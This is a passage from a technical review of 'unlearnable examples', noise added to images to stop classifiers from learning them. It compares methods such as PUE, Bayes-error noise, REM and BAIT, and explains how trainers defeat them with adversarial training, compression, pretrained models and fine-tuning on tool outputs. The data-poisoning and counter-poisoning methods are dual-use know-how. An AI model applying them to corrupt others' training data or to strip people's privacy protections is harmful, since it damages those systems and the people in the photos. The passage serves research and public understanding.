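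$$\bar q=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right).$$

If $t$ is the accuracy at quantile $\bar q$, the theorem states that

$$\Pr_\epsilon\big[A(\hat\theta+v+\epsilon)\le t\big]\ \ge\ q\qquad\text{for every shift }\|v\|_2\le\eta.$$

For $\eta=1$ and $\sigma=0.8$, $\bar q$ is 0.994, so the bound is close to the highest accuracy among the 1,000 copies. At much larger distances, 1,000 copies are too few to estimate the quantile, and the method returns no bound.

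Wang and colleagues also designed noise to lower this bound. Their provably unlearnable examples (PUE) use class-wise noise that minimises the training loss averaged over random changes to the source model's weights. With a poison budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PUE's bound at $\eta=1$ is 13.43%. The published bound for EM is 14.33%, but this includes 0.94 points added to offset a difference in the surrogates' own accuracy. Without that adjustment, EM's bound is 13.39%, almost the same as PUE's.

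The bound also gives little information about the networks a trainer would produce. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a shift of total length 1 changes each weight by about 0.0003. When Wang and colleagues trained ten networks on PUE, the weights typically differed by about 0.01 between runs, which puts the networks about 33 apart. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.8$ moves a copy about 2,650 from the surrogate in a random direction. Wang and colleagues argue that such wide noise makes the certified set cover ordinary training runs. The noise does give those runs some probability, but the 90% applies to randomly drawn weights, which training doesn't produce.

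In the PUE paper's own fine-tuning tests, the highest accuracy found around the surrogate, a network trained to tolerate random changes to its weights, was 15.31%. But an ordinary network trained on PUE recovered to 72.37% after fine-tuning on a fifth of the clean data.

The guarantee doesn't cover adversarial training either. With both budgets at 8/255, adversarial training gave 85.03% accuracy on PUE and 84.97% on clean data. Two kinds of augmentation also recovered more accuracy from PUE than from EM. MixUp, which blends pairs of images, gave 24.66% on PUE and 17.79% on EM, and learned augmentations gave 35.33% on PUE and 22.71% on EM.

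### Noise that raises the Bayes error

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, want a guarantee that holds for any training algorithm. They use the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a distribution:

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(y=c\,|\,x)\Big].$$

It is zero if every input determines its label and grows as the classes overlap. Because the true probabilities are unknown, the protector estimates them for each image from the labels of the other images, giving similar images more weight:

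$$\hat p(c\,|\,x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}[y_j=c]\,s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_j,x_i)},\qquad s(x_j,x_i)=e^{-\|x_j-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

For photographs, the method measures similarity between features from a ResNet-18 instead of between pixels. The protector then uses projected gradient ascent to raise the estimated Bayes error, changing the images within a poison budget of 8/255. This makes the classes overlap, much as entangled features (EntF) do. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%, and standard training on the altered images gave 28.12% accuracy.

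The theorem guarantees only that the estimated Bayes error doesn't fall if the steps are small enough, so the error may not rise at all. The proof also has a gap, because it bounds the size of the gradient, while the lemma it uses requires a bound on how fast the gradient changes.

Even a large increase in the true Bayes error wouldn't guarantee higher error on clean images. Suppose two classes have a single, normally distributed feature with means of $+1$ and $-1$ and a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier uses the feature's sign and errs 15.9% of the time. A protector with a budget of 0.5 moves the means to $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, which raises the Bayes error of the released data to 30.9%. But the best classifier for the released data still uses the sign, so its error on clean data stays at 15.9%. To raise that error, the noise must change which classifier fits the released data best,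 and the objective doesn't require that.

Adversarial training on images with Zhang and colleagues' noise reached 74.5% accuracy, which they describe as 21.5% below training on the original images. That figure only makes sense if the comparison is with standard training, which reached about 95% on clean data. Adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 reaches about 85% at a training budget of 8/255 and 90% at 4/255. The paper doesn't state its training budget, but the noise would account for a loss of about 11 points at 8/255 or 15 points at 4/255. Either loss would be partial, and the smaller is close to the 9.38 points that Zhu, Miao and colleagues measured for EntF when the poison and training budgets were equal.

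Mixing clean and altered images under standard training gave a more unusual result. Training on only a clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with EM noise raised accuracy to 92.51%, but adding it with Bayes-error noise lowered accuracy to 69.68%. If other groups can reproduce this, a protector who controls only half of a dataset could greatly reduce a model's accuracy even when the model also trains on 25,000 clean images. The paper gives no such figure for adversarial training.

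### Protecting part of a dataset

Robust error-minimising noise (REM) does not cause this harm when protected and clean data are mixed. Fu and colleagues protected different shares of CIFAR-10 with REM at a poison budget of 8/255, then adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on the mixture and on the clean part alone. All figures are percentages.

| Share protected | Mixture, training at 2/255 | Clean part alone, 2/255 | Mixture, training at 4/255 | Clean part alone, 4/255 |
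|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.36 | 91.30 | 89.60 | 88.17 |
| 40 | 90.22 | 90.31 | 89.34 | 86.76 |
| 60 | 88.45 | 88.65 | 89.61 | 85.07 |
| 80 | 82.98 | 83.37 | 88.09 | 79.41 |
| 100 | 30.69 | – | 48.16 | – |

At an adversarial-training budget of 2/255, protected images barely help the model once they make up 40% or more of the data, but they don't harm it. At 4/255, the model does learn from them. The effect is larger on CIFAR-100, where training at 4/255 on the clean fifth of the data alone gives 44.79% accuracy. Training on the mixture of clean and protected images gives 63.05%, only 1.45 points below the clean reference.

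A likely reason is that the noise can't help the network classify the clean images, so the network has to learn real features from them. Adversarial training at 4/255 then weakens the noise enough for the network to find the same features in the protected images. Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that a small share of PUE in a clean dataset won't hinder training, since authorised users can still train as usual.

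Whether one person can protect their photographs in a scraped dataset depends on what the model has to recognise. If the task is to tell dogs from cats, a few hundred protected pictures among millions make no measurable difference. But in face recognition each person is a class, so someone who protects every photo of themselves protects a whole class. Fowl and colleagues tested this on face photographs, adding noise of 8/255 only to the images of the users they wanted to protect. The model recognised those users 8% of the time, about half as often as with EM.

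That protection requires noise on every photo of the person, including old posts and pictures taken by friends. It also assumes the company trains a classifier on the photos. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong et al., 2021) describes a more common design, in which a fixed network converts each face to a list of features and the system gives a new photo the identity of the closest stored photo. A single clean photo could then be enough for a match.

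### The trainer who can wait

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mainly argue that the order of moves favours the trainer. They describe a game in which, each round, users upload newly protected photos and the trainer adds them to its collection. If the trainer later finds a method that defeats the noise used up to some date, it can train on photos from before that date and ignore newer ones. Faces change slowly enough that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can recognise the same person at 30.

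Better noise can't protect photos that have already been collected, so it doesn't lead to an arms race. Each photo has to withstand every method that appears while the person still looks much the same.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument on two tools that add noise to face photos, Fawkes and LowKey, using over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, but it had no effect on MagFace, a face-recognition model released in March 2021. LowKey, released in January 2021, failed against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP fine-tuned on faces. A trainer could have defeated either tool by switching to a newer model, even without knowing anything about the tool.

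A trainer who does know the tool doesn't need to wait. A tool for the public has to be available to everyone, so the trainer can run it on a public set of faces to get matching pairs of clean and protected photos. Fine-tuning the feature network on both makes it produce similar features for them. In the tests, networks trained this way identified protected users accurately, without the loss of accuracy on clean photos that adversarial training usually causes. Users can't see the trainer's model, so they never find out whether the noise worked.

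Secret randomness for each user might stop the trainer from learning the noise from examples. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider its design an open problem, and add that such randomness wouldn't help against a trainer who waits. A person who alters their appearance in front of a camera has the advantage instead, because they act after the model is fixed.

People can still recognise the faces in protected photos, so the information is still there, and a model that sees more as people do could use it. This is a general reason to expect that someone will defeat every kind of protective noise, though it isn't proof. The same reasoning applies to the noise artists add to their paintings to stop image generators from copying their style, since viewers must still be able to see the style.

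How much this matters depends on how long the data need protection. Noise that works for a year may be enough for a company whose dataset loses its value by then, but someone who wants to stay out of face-recognition systems needs protection for decades. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues see legislation as the only real remedy for such people, and warn that these tools could leave them worse off if they rely on the protection and post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

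### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of the experiments so far train a network from random weights, but many trainers start from a network pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet. They do this for other reasons, but it is also a countermeasure against the noise. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how noise with a poison budget of 8/255 affects a ResNet-18 trained from random weights and one trained from pretrained weights, both without adversarial training. BAIT is their own noise, and the synthetic patches are those of Yu and colleagues.

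| Noise | CIFAR-10, random start (%) | CIFAR-10, pretrained (%) | CIFAR-100, pretrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10 | 55.73 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 82.72 | 55.20 |
| REM | 15.18 | 74.46 | 55.22 |
| EM | 16.42 | 61.82 | 55.53 |
| Synthetic patches | 13.54 | 54.20 | 36.98 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 | 54.09 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 20.77 |

On CIFAR-100, starting from a pretrained model is enough to restore learning under four of the six noises, even though the adversarial-training budget here is zero, which is the best case for the protector when only budgets are compared. REM, designed to withstand adversarial training, protects CIFAR-10 less well than EM does.

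Pretrained networks already contain features that help predict the label from the picture, so training is less likely to make them rely on the noise. To check that these features were responsible, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, and accuracy on the protected data fell at each step. They also found that freezing one of the early layers, so that the noise couldn't disrupt it, raised accuracy for several kinds of noise.

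The pretrained ResNet-18 reaches only 84.10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, about ten points less than training from random weights usually gives. Larger pretrained models are less affected by the noise. Some vision transformers kept more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with TUE noise.

Making the noise with a pretrained source model isn't enough to solve the problem. It lowered accuracy on REM from 74.46% to 56.08% and on EM only from 61.82% to 59.84%. BAIT changes the objective as well. Let $\delta^j$ be the noise pattern for class $j$. The source model learns to classify images of each class $i$ with their own pattern $\delta^i$. The protector then adds the pattern of another class to the same images $x^i$ and adjusts it to minimise

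$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,j\big),\qquad j\ne i.$$

The model should classify a picture of a dog with the cat pattern as "cat". A pattern strong enough to override the picture's content also makes a pretrained network more likely to rely on it. The protector first targets the wrong class that the model rates most likely, then random classes, and finally the least likely class. Using all three stages lowered accuracy to 14.40%, compared with 23.68% for the first stage alone.

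BAIT also withstands moderate compression. Accuracy was 20.41% with JPEG at quality 30, but rose to 68.08% at quality 10, within six points of the accuracy for clean images compressed the same way. Li and colleagues report no test with adversarial training. Mixing in clean data weakens BAIT as it does other noises. With nine tenths of CIFAR-10 protected, accuracy was 71.88%, compared with 67.57% for the clean tenth alone. Images are protected before anyone trains on them, so BAIT also has to withstand pretrained models that don't exist yet.

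### What countermeasures cost the trainer

Supporters of unlearnable data can argue that the noise doesn't have to be unbreakable if it makes the data take a lot of work to use, as Liu and colleagues do for their linear noise.

With the ten PGD steps that Fu and colleagues use, adversarial training needs 11 gradient calculations per batch instead of one, so it takes roughly 11 times as long as standard training. They don't report the training time, but we can estimate it from their figures for making the noise. Training the REM source model took about 2.8 million gradient calculations and 22.6 hours on one graphics processor. At that speed, the trainer's 40,000 batches would take about 20 minutes with standard training and three and a half hours with adversarial training. The protector would therefore have spent more than six times as long as a trainer who responds with adversarial training.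 PUE takes even longer to make, about 40 hours for CIFAR-10 on an older processor.

The loss of accuracy is a stronger deterrent, particularly on harder data. Fu and colleagues measured it on clean images with a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Standard training (%) | Adversarial training, 4/255 (%) | Adversarial training, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.66 | 89.51 | 84.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.27 | 64.50 | 58.27 |
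| ImageNet, 100 classes | 80.66 | 66.62 | 53.12 |

A trainer who had to use an adversarial-training budget of 8/255 on the ImageNet subset would lose more than 27 points of accuracy, even if the noise had no further effect. If adversarial training were the only countermeasure, many trainers would probably look for other data.

Compression takes much less compute than adversarial training, because the trainer compresses each image once and training then takes no longer than usual. On clean CIFAR-10, JPEG compression at quality 10 lowers a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy by about 10 points, roughly the same drop that adversarial training at 8/255 causes in a network trained from random weights. At quality 30, the pretrained network loses only about six points. Starting from a pretrained model can also save the trainer time, and Li and colleagues note that trainers commonly do so because training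 from scratch needs so much labelled data. Noise that fails against a pretrained model therefore puts no extra burden on the trainer.

The cost argument is strongest when the protector only wants the trainer to leave the images out. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a trainer with access to the protection tools could detect protected photos almost perfectly. A company with millions of other pictures may find it easier to discard these photos than to undo the noise. That would give the person in the photos what they wanted, provided the company deletes them instead of keeping them until a better model comes along.
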